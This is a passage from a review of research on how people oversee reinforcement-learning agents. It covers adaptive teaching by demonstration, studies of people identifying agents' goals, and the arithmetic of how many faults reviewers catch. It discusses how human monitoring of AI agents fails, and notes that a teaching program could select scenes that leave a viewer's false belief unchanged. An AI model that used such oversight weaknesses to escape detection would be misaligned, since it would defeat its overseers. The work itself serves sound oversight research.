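The whole loss on easy tests came from the group that saw the new demonstrations without a gradual introduction, so surprising demonstrations don't have to harm people's grasp of the basics. But in two of the three tasks, the researchers also made the program pick less informative scenes for this group, with 70% of the greatest possible gain, to give every group the same number of demonstrations. The study can't separate the effect of these scenes from the effect of meeting all the features at once.

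Participants found the new demonstrations more demanding and replayed them slightly more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few may have differed too much from what people expected. A program that chooses scenes only by how many weights they rule out will favour very surprising ones, which a person may not be able to absorb.

### Testing the viewer along the way

A program that plans every demonstration in advance has to assume that the viewer learns the intended lesson from each one. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests during the teaching so that the program can check whether the viewer has learned it.

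The program tracks the viewer's beliefs with a particle filter, a standard method for estimating something uncertain by using many guesses. Each guess, or particle, is one set of weights she might have in mind, and the program records how plausible it is. After a demonstration, guesses that fit it keep their plausibility, and the others lose more the further they are from fitting. When the viewer gets a test wrong, the program makes the same adjustment in favour of the guesses under which her answer would have been right. From time to time it replaces implausible guesses with more plausible ones, and it resets the filter if her answers conflict too strongly with everything it has assumed.

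For example, the program might start with equal odds that a viewer thinks the robot will go up to three or up to five extra steps to recharge. She sees the robot ignore a charger that is four steps out of its way. If a mismatch cuts a guess's plausibility to a tenth, the program now assigns a 91% probability to three. In a test, she then predicts that the robot will go four extra steps to recharge. Her answer fits five but not three, so the probabilities return to 50% each, which allows for the chance that she didn't take in the demonstration. The 2022 program would have ruled out five for good after the demonstration, so it could not have accounted for her answer.

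Each lesson covers one trade-off, such as how strongly the robot avoids mud. After the demonstrations, the viewer takes a test in a scene that looks different and has more clutter. If she is wrong, she sees her path next to the correct one, followed by a simple demonstration aimed at her mistake. She then takes another test. If she fails again, she gets further tests with corrections until she succeeds.

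Lee and colleagues compared three versions of this teaching on the delivery and skateboard tasks, with 68 people in each group. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw corrections. The third also got extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task.

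The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's predicted path would earn than the best path. If the best path loses six points and the participant's path loses eight, the regret is two. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full loop, a 43% reduction from demonstrations alone (p = .027). Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. For the delivery task, the averages work out to about 0.22 and 0.15.

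This is the best evidence that adapting to the viewer helps, but it doesn't show that the model of her beliefs was responsible. People in the full loop also practised the kind of question they would face at the end, and saw which of their answers were wrong. The group given tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations had both of these advantages too. Its regret was 0.13 lower than that of the group given only demonstrations, compared with 0.18 lower for the full loop. It did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so it is unclear how much each part contributed. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers could have given some participants the extra demonstrations that the program had chosen for somebody else.

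Practice and corrections could also help a viewer who only matches new scenes to old ones, because each corrected test gives her another scene to remember. The program might teach her successfully even though its model of her reasoning was wrong.

Regret also doesn't show whether people made fewer mistakes or only less serious ones. The people who had seen only demonstrations had higher regret, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot (p = .41). So an overseer who decides for herself when she has seen enough could stop too early.

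### Correcting the robot's mistakes

School pupils sometimes learn more from finding the error in a wrong solution than from solving the problem themselves. Narayan tried this with robots, using a fixed set of lessons from the closed-loop work. After each lesson, a control group predicted the robot's path in a new scene. A second group also explained its prediction. A third saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. To find convincing wrong paths, Narayan picked the most common mistakes from earlier participants' answers. One was to send the robot through mud because the penalty for mud seemed smaller than the penalty for two steps.

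The study had 39 participants, and 30 came back about a day later for a second test. The type of exercise had no significant effect on either test, whether performance was measured by correct paths (p = .53 and .87) or by regret (p = .70 and .93). Between the tests, the two groups that gave explanations improved slightly and the control group got slightly worse, which is the basis for the suggestion that explaining and correcting help people remember. Those differences were not significant either, and only eight to twelve people per group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group. Some participants wrote brief or nonsensical explanations, so they may have skipped the thinking that the exercise was meant to prompt.

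The explanations are evidence of how viewers reason. Of the 25 people who had to give them, 15 wrote mostly about features and their costs, as an IRL viewer would, and two wrote mostly about copying earlier demonstrations. The other eight mostly restated the task, said how confused or confident they were, or wrote something else. Two people sorted the explanations and agreed on 78% of the 72 that both read. The people who wrote about costs tended to predict best, though some of the groups they outperformed had only two to four members.

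These results look very different from those of the HIV task, in which most people matched graphs. Narayan's participants knew which features the robot's objective depended on, and they repeatedly had to give reasons. Either could encourage people to think about costs. A list of features and a request for reasons might therefore help overseers understand an agent's objective, even if no program adapts the demonstrations to the viewer.

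### Starting from what a person already believes

Viewers often bring beliefs with them. An engineer who knows last year's version of a robot will expect the new one to behave in the same way, and she needs to see where it doesn't. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, describe a program that first questions the viewer to find out what she believes and then picks examples for her. (Harrison Huang, the second author, is not the Huang of the driving study.)

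The program works with a list of policies that the viewer might have in mind. For a rescue robot with four jobs, such as putting out a fire and clearing debris, the list contains the 24 orders in which it could do them. The program asks what the robot will do in a particular situation, and chooses the situation whose answer should reveal most about which policy she has in mind. It also allows for the possibility that she misunderstands an example:

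new belief = p × (belief if she understood the example) + (1 − p) × (old belief)

Here *p* is the chance that she understood. It starts at 0.5 and then follows the share of questions she has answered correctly. If understanding an example would raise her belief in the true policy from 0.2 to 0.6, and *p* is 0.5, the program sets its estimate of her belief to 0.4.

In simulations, about 12 answers were enough for a fair estimate of what the viewer believed, and viewers learned a new policy faster from personalised examples. But the simulated viewers all updated their beliefs by the program's own formula, so the simulations show that the method works on viewers who learn that way.

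The program had more difficulty with real viewers. Qian and colleagues told 33 people online what a robot's goal was, and the program tried to work out from 12 answers what each person had been told. For the rescue robot, it found the right policy for 12 people, and for another seven it found one that agreed with the right policy in about 96% of situations. For a robot that navigated to certain doors, it found the right policy for only two of the 33 people, barely better than picking at random from its list of 32 policies, though it found a very similar policy for another 12. Part of the problem was that participants' answers about the navigation robot matched what they had been told only half the time.

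Qian and colleagues then taught 30 university students in person. Everyone first learned one policy, heard that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour, and saw six examples of the new policy. For half the students, the program chose these examples to suit their answers. In the final test, students had to rank the robot's objectives by priority, delete false ones from the list and add any that were missing. This task is closer to naming an objective than predicting a path is. Students with personalised examples scored 86% for the navigation robot and 88% for the rescue robot, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. Qian and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no p-value. With only 15 students in each group, a few unusually good or poor learners could account for much of the gap.

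Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a method that does without a list of candidates, in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Their program samples from all the reward functions that the viewer might believe in and gives each action a score:

score = probability of the action under the true reward ÷ its average probability under the sampled rewards

If the robot would take an action 90% of the time, and the action's probability averages 30% across the viewer's possible beliefs, the score is 3. The program then plans a route through the situations with the highest total score, which makes the demonstration typical of the robot but surprising to the viewer. In a grid world with three goals of different value, a simulated viewer inferred the reward more accurately from these demonstrations than from baseline ones. The researchers have not tested the method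 on people or compared it with other teaching programs yet.

### Letting viewers choose the scenes

A viewer may know better than any program what she is unsure about. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022), people could set up a situation and see what the robot would do in it. The 24 participants learned about three robots, used for rescue, navigation and recycling, from 25 examples per robot. For one robot, a version of Huang and colleagues' program chose all the examples. For another, the participant chose them all. For the remaining robot, she could mix her own choices with those of a new program that planned several examples ahead.

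Participants did well overall, correctly predicting 75% of the robots' actions and scoring 3.56 out of 5 when they ranked the robots' objectives. How the examples were chosen had no significant effect on either measure (p = .17 and .22). Participants who saw a mix of the program's choices and their own correctly predicted the recycling robot's actions 90% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the program's choices, but each figure comes from just eight people. Participants who chose all the examples themselves did about as well as those who saw a mix.

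If that result holds up in larger studies, letting viewers ask questions may matter more than modelling them. An overseer who suspects a problem could ask to see what a car does when an ambulance comes up behind it. A program choosing demonstrations without knowing her suspicion might never show her that. But she needs a simulator that can show the situations she asks about, and she will ask only about those she thinks of.

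People had the most trouble with the navigation robot, although it had only 400 possible situations, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Qian and Unhelkar think this is because the navigation robot sometimes drove backwards, which people didn't expect. The number of possible situations may therefore be a poor guide to how much teaching a viewer needs.

### What the programs must know in advance

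All these programs need a description of what the viewer might believe. Lee and colleagues needed only three weights, but the description grows quickly as the agent becomes more complex. A rescue robot with ten jobs instead of four could do them in 3,628,800 different orders. A program can sample from that many orders, but it can't work out which one a person has in mind from a dozen answers. It is also unclear whether findings from small tasks apply to larger ones. Introducing features gradually had no detectable effect in the 2022 study, and Lee and colleagues suspect that three features were too few for anyone to need it.

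The description also has to contain the features that the viewer is thinking about. Suppose she believes that the robot prefers the right-hand side of the map, so she predicts a detour to the right where it actually drives straight through mud. A particle filter that represents only mud, recharging and steps will infer that she overestimates the penalty for mud, and the program will show her another scene about mud. If the robot happens to pass on the right in that scene, she will keep her belief. Some of Lage and colleagues' grid-world participants held beliefs of this kind. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their program, which assumes that its list of policies can represent whatever the viewer expects.

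Lee and colleagues also assume that the robot always takes the best path. If a robot entered mud by mistake and the program used the clip anyway, a viewer who trusted the clip would conclude that mud carried only a small penalty. The programs by Qian and Unhelkar and their colleagues don't need this assumption, because they teach what the robot does in each situation, whether or not it is optimal for any reward. But a viewer taught this way may not know which of the robot's actions are mistakes.

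Finally, the program has to have the right answer, and its designers have to want the viewer to learn it. The calculation that finds the scene most likely to correct a false belief could just as easily find scenes that leave the belief unchanged, so an overseer has to trust whoever runs the program. Even honest developers can mislead her if they are wrong about their own agent. Suppose a closed-loop program teaches people about the CoinRun agent and marks their predictions against the best route to the coin. If a viewer correctly predicts that the agent will run past a misplaced coin, the program marks her wrong and gives her extra lessons until she predicts that the agent will stop for it. The developers could prevent this by marking her answers against the agent's actual behaviour, as long as they thought to include a level where the coin had been moved.

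## How often people name the right goal, and how often oversight needs them to

People who studied summaries of the HIV and grid-world agents got most of their predictions wrong, but predictions are only indirect evidence of whether people know an agent's objective. Towers and colleagues asked people to name the goals of their four Ms. Pac-Man agents, and participants chose the wrong goal about two thirds of the time.

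### Naming Ms. Pac-Man's goal

Participants chose from four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. (An energy pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, which lets Ms. Pac-Man eat them.) The agent with the last goal lost half a point for every time step it stayed alive, while the other three could only gain points.

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online and gave each of them 16 questions, four for each of these kinds of explanation:

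- a video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training
- a description and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the next action.

Each question showed a screen from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision on that screen. With 20 screens, four agents and five people per question, each kind of explanation received 400 answers.

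| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 5 |

The video was clearly the most useful, but people confused goals that lead to similar play. They were right 69% of the time about the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts, but only 41% about the agent that ate dots. For the dot-eating agent, more answers named energy pills and ghosts (46 of 100) than dots. An agent that clears the maze of dots will also eat energy pills along the way, so a short video may not show which it is trying to eat.

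The 34.9% for expected rewards depends heavily on one goal. Only the losing agent ever expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could identify its goal. Even with that clue, people identified it 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, about 30% of answers were right.

When participants saw only the next action, they correctly named the goal of the agent trying to survive 46.5% of the time, and averaged about 23% for the other agents. Each goal was the right answer 100 times, but participants chose survival 144 times, dots 111 times, losing a life 86 times, and energy pills and ghosts 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants chose energy pills and ghosts, a rational goal, even less often than losing a life. Participants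 may have fallen back on the most familiar ways to play.

The answers about the losing agent matter most for oversight, since its objective, to die, is the only one of the four that no developer would want. With the video, people identified this objective in 45 of 100 answers. In another 49, they mistook it for an agent with a sensible goal, either going after energy pills and ghosts (28) or surviving (21).

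With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every agent. People most often thought the dot-eating agent and the surviving agent were both after energy pills and ghosts, the agent that was after those was trying to survive, and the losing agent was after dots. Towers and colleagues say a saliency map works only if the neural network relies on the same parts of the screen that people think matter for a given goal. A viewer who sees a highlighted ghost has to guess whether the agent is trying to eat it, avoid it or run into it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 study of saliency maps for game-playing agents, had already questioned whether the maps usefully explain agents' behaviour, although researchers often used them to do so.

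### Confidence without accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in each answer. The table gives the share of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Expected rewards | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
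| Next action | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

When people watched the video, their more confident answers were right more often, except for five answers at the lowest confidence level. But even the very confident answers were wrong 40% of the time.

With the next action, people were very confident in 48 answers, and only ten of those (20.8%) were right. Guessing would have produced about twelve right answers, so this result doesn't show that high confidence made people less accurate. Accuracy was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels, although Towers and colleagues describe it as falling with each step up in confidence. People felt confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers and were right in 28% of those, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

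People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how well they worked. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding at 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They gave expected rewards the lowest rating, 3.01, despite doing second best with them. A sentence such as "Ms. Pac-Man will turn left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent.

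An overseer could try accepting only confident judgements and sending the rest for review. With the video, this would set aside about a third of the answers and raise accuracy among those kept from 53% to 57%, but with the next action it would not help.

Thinking longer might help a little. People took longer to give correct answers about the next action than wrong ones (p = .029), and Towers and colleagues suggest that they used the time to imagine how the action could serve each goal. The study found no such difference for the other three explanations, and the difference it did find would not be significant after correcting for four tests.

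### Would an overseer do better or worse?

Only the video resembles a demonstration, so the other three results provide little evidence about behaviour summaries. Even the video was a single clip, which a program picked because it resembled the screen in the question. Several clips chosen to distinguish the four goals might well have produced a better score.

On the other hand, participants chose from a short list that included the true goal, while an overseer who suspects an unintended objective has to think of what it might be. The 53% could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of how well overseers would do with a good summary.

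Towers and colleagues noticed that the agents also sometimes chose moves that were poor for their own goals, and a viewer could reasonably take such a move as evidence of a different goal. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Nobody got more than nine of the 16 questions right.

### Ranking what an agent values

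People may find it easier to say which of two things matters more to an agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could do this, with 127 participants studying highway-driving agents and 159 studying Pac-Man agents. Participants compared an agent's priorities, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, although Towers and colleagues describe the task as choosing the better agent. Participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right.

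Some participants watched video clips, while others saw still images with bar charts of how much reward of each kind the agent expected from its actions. The bar charts improved people's answers in both the Pac-Man and highway settings. In Pac-Man, choosing the scenes with HIGHLIGHTS helped people who had only clips, but it made no significant difference in the highway setting.

People found it hard to rank priorities that were close in value. One car earned eight points for speeding up and five for changing lanes. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips correctly put speed first 26% of the time, and those who watched randomly chosen clips did so 18% of the time. Neither group did better than guessing, perhaps because a car that wants to go fast has to keep changing lanes to overtake. With the bar charts, people were right 55% of the time for HIGHLIGHTS scenes and 44% for random ones. The charts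 came from the agent's own estimates of each kind of reward. Most agents don't keep these estimates separately, so developers have to build the agent to do so.

The right answer can also be hard to determine. In the study's Pac-Man game, an ordinary pill earned the fewest points, but the maze held so many that an agent with unmodified rewards concentrated on them. Ranking the agents' priorities by points alone would have given a different order, so Septon and colleagues worked them out from the agents' action values and several full games.

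Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, asked participants which object mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. Everyone saw five important scenes per agent, and some also saw altered versions meant to show what would have made the agent act differently. If the agent heads for a pill once a ghost is removed, for example, the viewer can infer that the ghost had been keeping the agent away.

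Participants could choose up to two objects, but earned a point only if they chose the right one alone. People who saw just the scenes averaged 0.8 out of 3. Someone who picked one object at random, excluding Pac-Man, would average 0.6. Altered pictures from an older program raised the average to 1.18, and those from the researchers' new program to 1.65.

When Huber and colleagues fed the altered pictures back to the agents, the new program's pictures produced the intended change of action only 46% to 59% of the time, and the older program's did so 20% to 28% of the time. Viewers may have learned mainly from which objects changed, whether or not the change had the intended effect.

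Exclusions may also explain part of the gain. The researchers dropped seven of the 30 people who had the new pictures and none of the 30 who had no pictures. People could be dropped for ignoring the pictures, and this rule could remove careless participants only from the groups that had pictures.

The same people then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The altered pictures made no significant difference to these choices, although they had helped people identify the agents' goals. Huber and colleagues explain that a person also has to know which strategy works. An aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

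### Picking the better agent and the better update

Clips can help people choose between agents that differ in skill. In the first of Amir and Amir's two experiments (40 participants), the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones. Someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

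Clips of the start of a game were much worse. They misled participants most about the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games, which should have been the easiest pair to compare. The better agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants expected it to die first. An overseer who only has time to watch the start of a recording could make the same mistake.

In the second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS again led to better choices than random clips, but people felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

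Developers often need to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected an agent's moves in a grid world over five rounds. After each round, a program proposed the policy that best matched their corrections so far. Most participants compared the old and new policies side by side and chose one, while a control group received every update automatically. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

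A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards. When an update was harmful, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who watched the policies on the board where their scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

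The familiar board was misleading because an agent can improve there and get worse elsewhere. But people who saw it were better at judging performance on that board. They judged helpful updates correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the contrasting board.

The contrasting board helps only if the program already has a reliable score for what the user wants, because it uses that score to find the board. Participants also knew how many points each ball and lava tile was worth, so they had to judge how well a policy served a known objective, which is easier than working out an unknown one.

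### Finding the cause of a failure

People can do well when they know that something has gone wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a robot that failed to make coffee in a game world with invented recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings, and participants had to pick which object had changed and how. There were 16 possible answers, so a guess would be right about 6% of the time.

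All participants saw a video and four snapshots. Those who also saw pictures of what the robot had expected its surroundings to look like were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who didn't, and reported less mental effort.

People had the most trouble when the missing object was one that the robot had come to depend on but the recipe didn't need. Only 27% of people with the extra pictures and 3% of those without them found the cause, compared with 84% and 42% when the recipe needed the missing object. People seem to look first for causes that make sense given the task. An agent that has learned to follow an irrelevant feature, as the CoinRun agent did, would be hard to diagnose for the same reason.

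Singh and colleagues trained the robots to be brittle, and every scenario contained a failure, whereas an overseer usually has to decide whether there is a fault at all.

### Reviewing a thousand policies

These success rates don't show whether people are accurate enough to oversee an agent, because that also depends on how common faults are. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the same problem in security screening. How often a test misses a real threat or flags an innocent person depends on its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and how rare threats are.

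Suppose a company reviews 1,000 policies, 20 of which have the wrong objective. A reviewer who studies a summary of each policy flags 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The 60% lies between the 45% of answers that identified the losing Ms. Pac-Man agent from a video and the 73% of harmful updates that people caught with the contrasting board, but a real reviewer might do better or worse.

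| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right objective | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of her 110 flags are real, or about one in nine. If two of the 1,000 policies were faulty, she would raise about 101 flags, and probably only one would be real.

She judges 894 of the 1,000 policies correctly. Someone who approved everything without looking would judge 980 correctly and catch no faults, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of her work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system. By that standard she is useful, because she cuts the number of faulty policies in use from 20 to eight.

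Whether eight is acceptable depends on what the policies control. Eight delivery robots that take needless detours would be a nuisance, but eight driving policies that undervalue cyclists' safety could kill people. To let through only one in 20 faulty policies, the reviewer would have to catch 95% of them. Participants fell short of 95% at naming Ms. Pac-Man's goal, rejecting harmful updates and finding out why the coffee robot had failed.

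### Asking more reviewers

The company could have three people review each policy and go by the majority. If they err independently, the chance that at least two of them catch a fault is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. They would catch 13 faulty policies instead of 12. The main benefit is fewer false alarms, since the majority would wrongly flag 27 sound policies instead of 98.

Acting on any single flag would catch 94% of the faulty policies, or about 19 of the 20, but also about 266 sound ones.

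If three reviewers make all the same mistakes, they do no better than one under either rule. Reviewers who watch the same summary will make some of the same mistakes, because they will all miss a fault that shows only in situations the summary left out. They may also misread the evidence in the same way. With the saliency maps, a vote among all the participants would have picked the wrong goal for every Ms. Pac-Man agent.

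A majority vote can catch fewer faults than a single reviewer. People who saw the familiar board caught 42% of harmful updates. If three independent reviewers each catch faults at that rate, a majority of them will catch only 38%. The company might gain more by giving the reviewers different clips, including some from unusual situations, than by adding reviewers.

### When to raise a flag

A reviewer can catch more faults by flagging more readily, without getting any better at recognising them. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted decisions, describes sensitivity as the ability to tell signal (here, a wrong objective) from noise, and the criterion as the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding.

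The next table shows what happens if the reviewer changes only her criterion. The assumption is that her suspicion follows one bell curve for sound policies and another of the same width for faulty ones, with averages about 1.5 standard deviations apart, which matches the 60% and 10% in the example. The last three columns give the total harm from her mistakes, measured in false alarms, if a missed fault is 5, 20 or 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

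| She flags policies | Faulty, caught | Faulty, missed | Sound, flagged | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reluctantly | 4 | 16 | 10 | 90 | 330 | 1,610 |
| as in the example | 12 | 8 | 98 | 138 | 258 | 898 |
| readily | 17 | 3 | 294 | 309 | 354 | 594 |

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, she does best to flag reluctantly. If it is 20 times as bad, the criterion from the example is the best of the three. If it is 100 times as bad, she should flag readily, even though almost 95% of her flags will then be false.

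*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* includes a 2018 account of the best criterion, which follows from how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. For a single policy, the reviewer should raise a flag if:

chance of a fault × cost of a miss > chance of no fault × cost of a false alarm

If missing a faulty policy is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should flag any policy that she thinks has more than about a 5% chance of being faulty. If she flags only the policies that seem more likely than not to be faulty, she is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

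The rule works only if her estimate of the chances is roughly right. If she feels 98% sure that a policy is sound, she would approve it under this rule, even if one in five of the policies she feels that sure about is faulty. The Ms. Pac-Man results suggest that people can easily be that overconfident.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the company does with a flagged policy. If it abandons the policy, each false alarm wastes a working agent, so the reviewer has reason to be reluctant to flag. She can flag readily if the company just runs a few more simulations.

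Suppose a thorough investigation confirms 90% of the real faults and clears 95% of the sound policies. If the reviewer flags as in the example, the company investigates 110 policies, stops 11 of the 20 faulty policies and wrongly blocks five sound ones. If she flags more readily, it investigates 311, stops 15 and wrongly blocks 15. The investigation can't catch faulty policies that she has already approved, so an accurate investigation is a reason to flag more. But investigations can take a lot of time. The National Research Council describes the same difficulty in security screening, where investigators may spend a long time looking for a few real threats among the many people who test positive.

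A weak second check could leave the company worse off. Suppose the company sends each flagged policy to a second reviewer, who also catches 60% of faults, and blocks the policy only if she agrees. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, they stop only about seven of the 20 faulty policies, compared with 12 if the company acted on the first reviewer's flags alone.

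## Written summaries, stated objectives and language-model agents

The reviewers in these calculations had to infer each agent's objective from its behaviour. The company could instead tell them the objective, or give them a written account of how the agent behaves. They would then not have to infer the objective from behaviour, provided the account was right and they could work out what it implied.

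### Showing people the reward function

People can learn to predict a robot's behaviour without being able to state its objective. At the end of the closed-loop teaching study, Lee asked participants to guess the weight of each feature in the robots' reward functions, and checked only whether the signs were right. Someone who thought the delivery robot gained points from mud, for example, would have the wrong sign.

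| Teaching | Right signs, delivery task | Right signs, skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52% (34 of 66) | 55% (36 of 66) |
| With tests and corrections | 54% (37 of 68) | 52% (34 of 66) |
| Full loop | 59% (40 of 68) | 54% (37 of 68) |

In the skateboard task, the full loop roughly halved people's regret when they predicted the robot's path, but it didn't make them better at getting the signs right. Lee had not expected so many mistakes, and takes them as further evidence that people don't infer rewards in the way the teaching program assumes. The question itself may have caused some of the mistakes, because someone who knew that mud takes away three points might have written 3 instead of −3.

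A person who has read the reward function should at least know what it penalises. To find out whether she understands more than that, Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests:

- She describes in her own words how the robot makes decisions.
- She picks the features that matter from a longer list and gives them weights.
- She chooses the best of several paths.
- She demonstrates what she thinks is the best path.

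In the first two tests, a viewer's score is the overlap between her answer and the truth. For each, the researchers list the features and every comparison between two weights. They then divide the number of items the lists share by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends on mud, recharging and steps, in that order of weight. The true list has three features and three comparisons, or six items in all. A viewer who names mud, shade and steps, in that order, also has six items. The two lists share mud, steps and the comparison between them, so she scores three out of nine.

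In the last test, her score depends on how much reward her path would earn:

score = 1 − (reward of the best path − reward of her path) ÷ reward of the best path

If the best path earns 10 points and hers earns 8, she scores 0.8. The formula assumes that the best path earns a positive total. The viewer who thinks the objective concerns shade could get a perfect score here if all the mud in the test scenes were in the shade and there were no charger nearby.

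People who have just read the weights can do well on the second test by repeating them. The path tests are better evidence that they can use what they read. Lee reports that Sanneman and Shah later found that people who saw the weights did better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, in a grid world and in a task with waypoints, and also rated their explanation more highly.

Reading weights still takes effort. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* reported that people understood reward functions with more features less well and found them more work. Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do while they received an explanation, which is closer to the situation of an overseer watching several screens. Abstractions again did well, but the results suggested that the designer has to choose ones that suit the task and the user.

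An abstraction that suits one purpose can hide what somebody else needs to know. The self-driving car's reward function has separate weights for acceleration and turning, and a designer might merge them into a single feature called comfort. A passenger would probably lose nothing, but an engineer who wanted to know why the car brakes so hard could no longer see that the reward function gives acceleration little weight and turning a lot. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) treats choosing an abstraction as a compression problem, where the aim is to shorten the description while keeping as much useful information as possible. Someone has to decide beforehand which information is useful, which is difficult when the overseer is looking for a fault nobody has thought of.

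Another way to show people an agent's objective is to chart the parts that make up its expected reward. Such charts helped participants in experiments by Septon and colleagues rank an agent's priorities. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a less encouraging result. It divided 124 people into four groups to study an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw reward charts, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and the fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The different tasks may explain the different results. Septon and colleagues asked which of two things mattered more to the agent, which a reward chart comes close to showing directly, whereas the strategy-game participants had to predict the agent's actions and describe how it made decisions.

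Lee designed an experiment to test whether people still need demonstrations when they know the weights. One group saw the weights as numbers and a bar graph, then took the tests without any teaching. A second group had the full teaching loop without the weights, and a third had both. The weights stayed on the screen throughout so that nobody had to remember them, and the tests asked people to predict complete paths in new scenes. Lee expected the combination to work best and the weights alone to work worst, although the comparison with HIGHLIGHTS might suggest the opposite. HIGHLIGHTS clips are a weaker alternative to the weights than the teaching loop is, because the program that picks the clips does not model what viewers believe, and viewers get no practice.

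If the combined group did better, it would be hard to credit the demonstrations alone, because those participants would also have practised predicting paths and seen corrections. A group given the weights and the practice questions, but no demonstrations, would separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the practice. Lee and colleagues studied the same combination of demonstrations and reward communication in their 2025 paper.

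### Naming the feature that the robot has got wrong

Sometimes an overseer needs to know only which part of an objective is wrong. She could spot the problem by watching a robot act on what it has learned, or the robot's software could name the feature that is wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compared these options using a robot arm that carried a mug of coffee across a table. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright and low, and to stay away from people and from a laptop. The participants taught the robot by guiding its arm. They were not overseers in the usual sense, but they needed to know what the robot had learned incorrectly to correct it well.

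The robot's side of the problem is the overseer's problem in reverse. Suppose a teacher's demonstrations pass the laptop at all sorts of distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. Merker and colleagues express the probability that she demonstrates a given path as:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path))

For each feature *i*, φᵢ(path) is the amount of the feature along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. βᵢ and θᵢ affect her choice only through their product. If either is zero for the laptop, the laptop has no influence on her path, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which one is zero.

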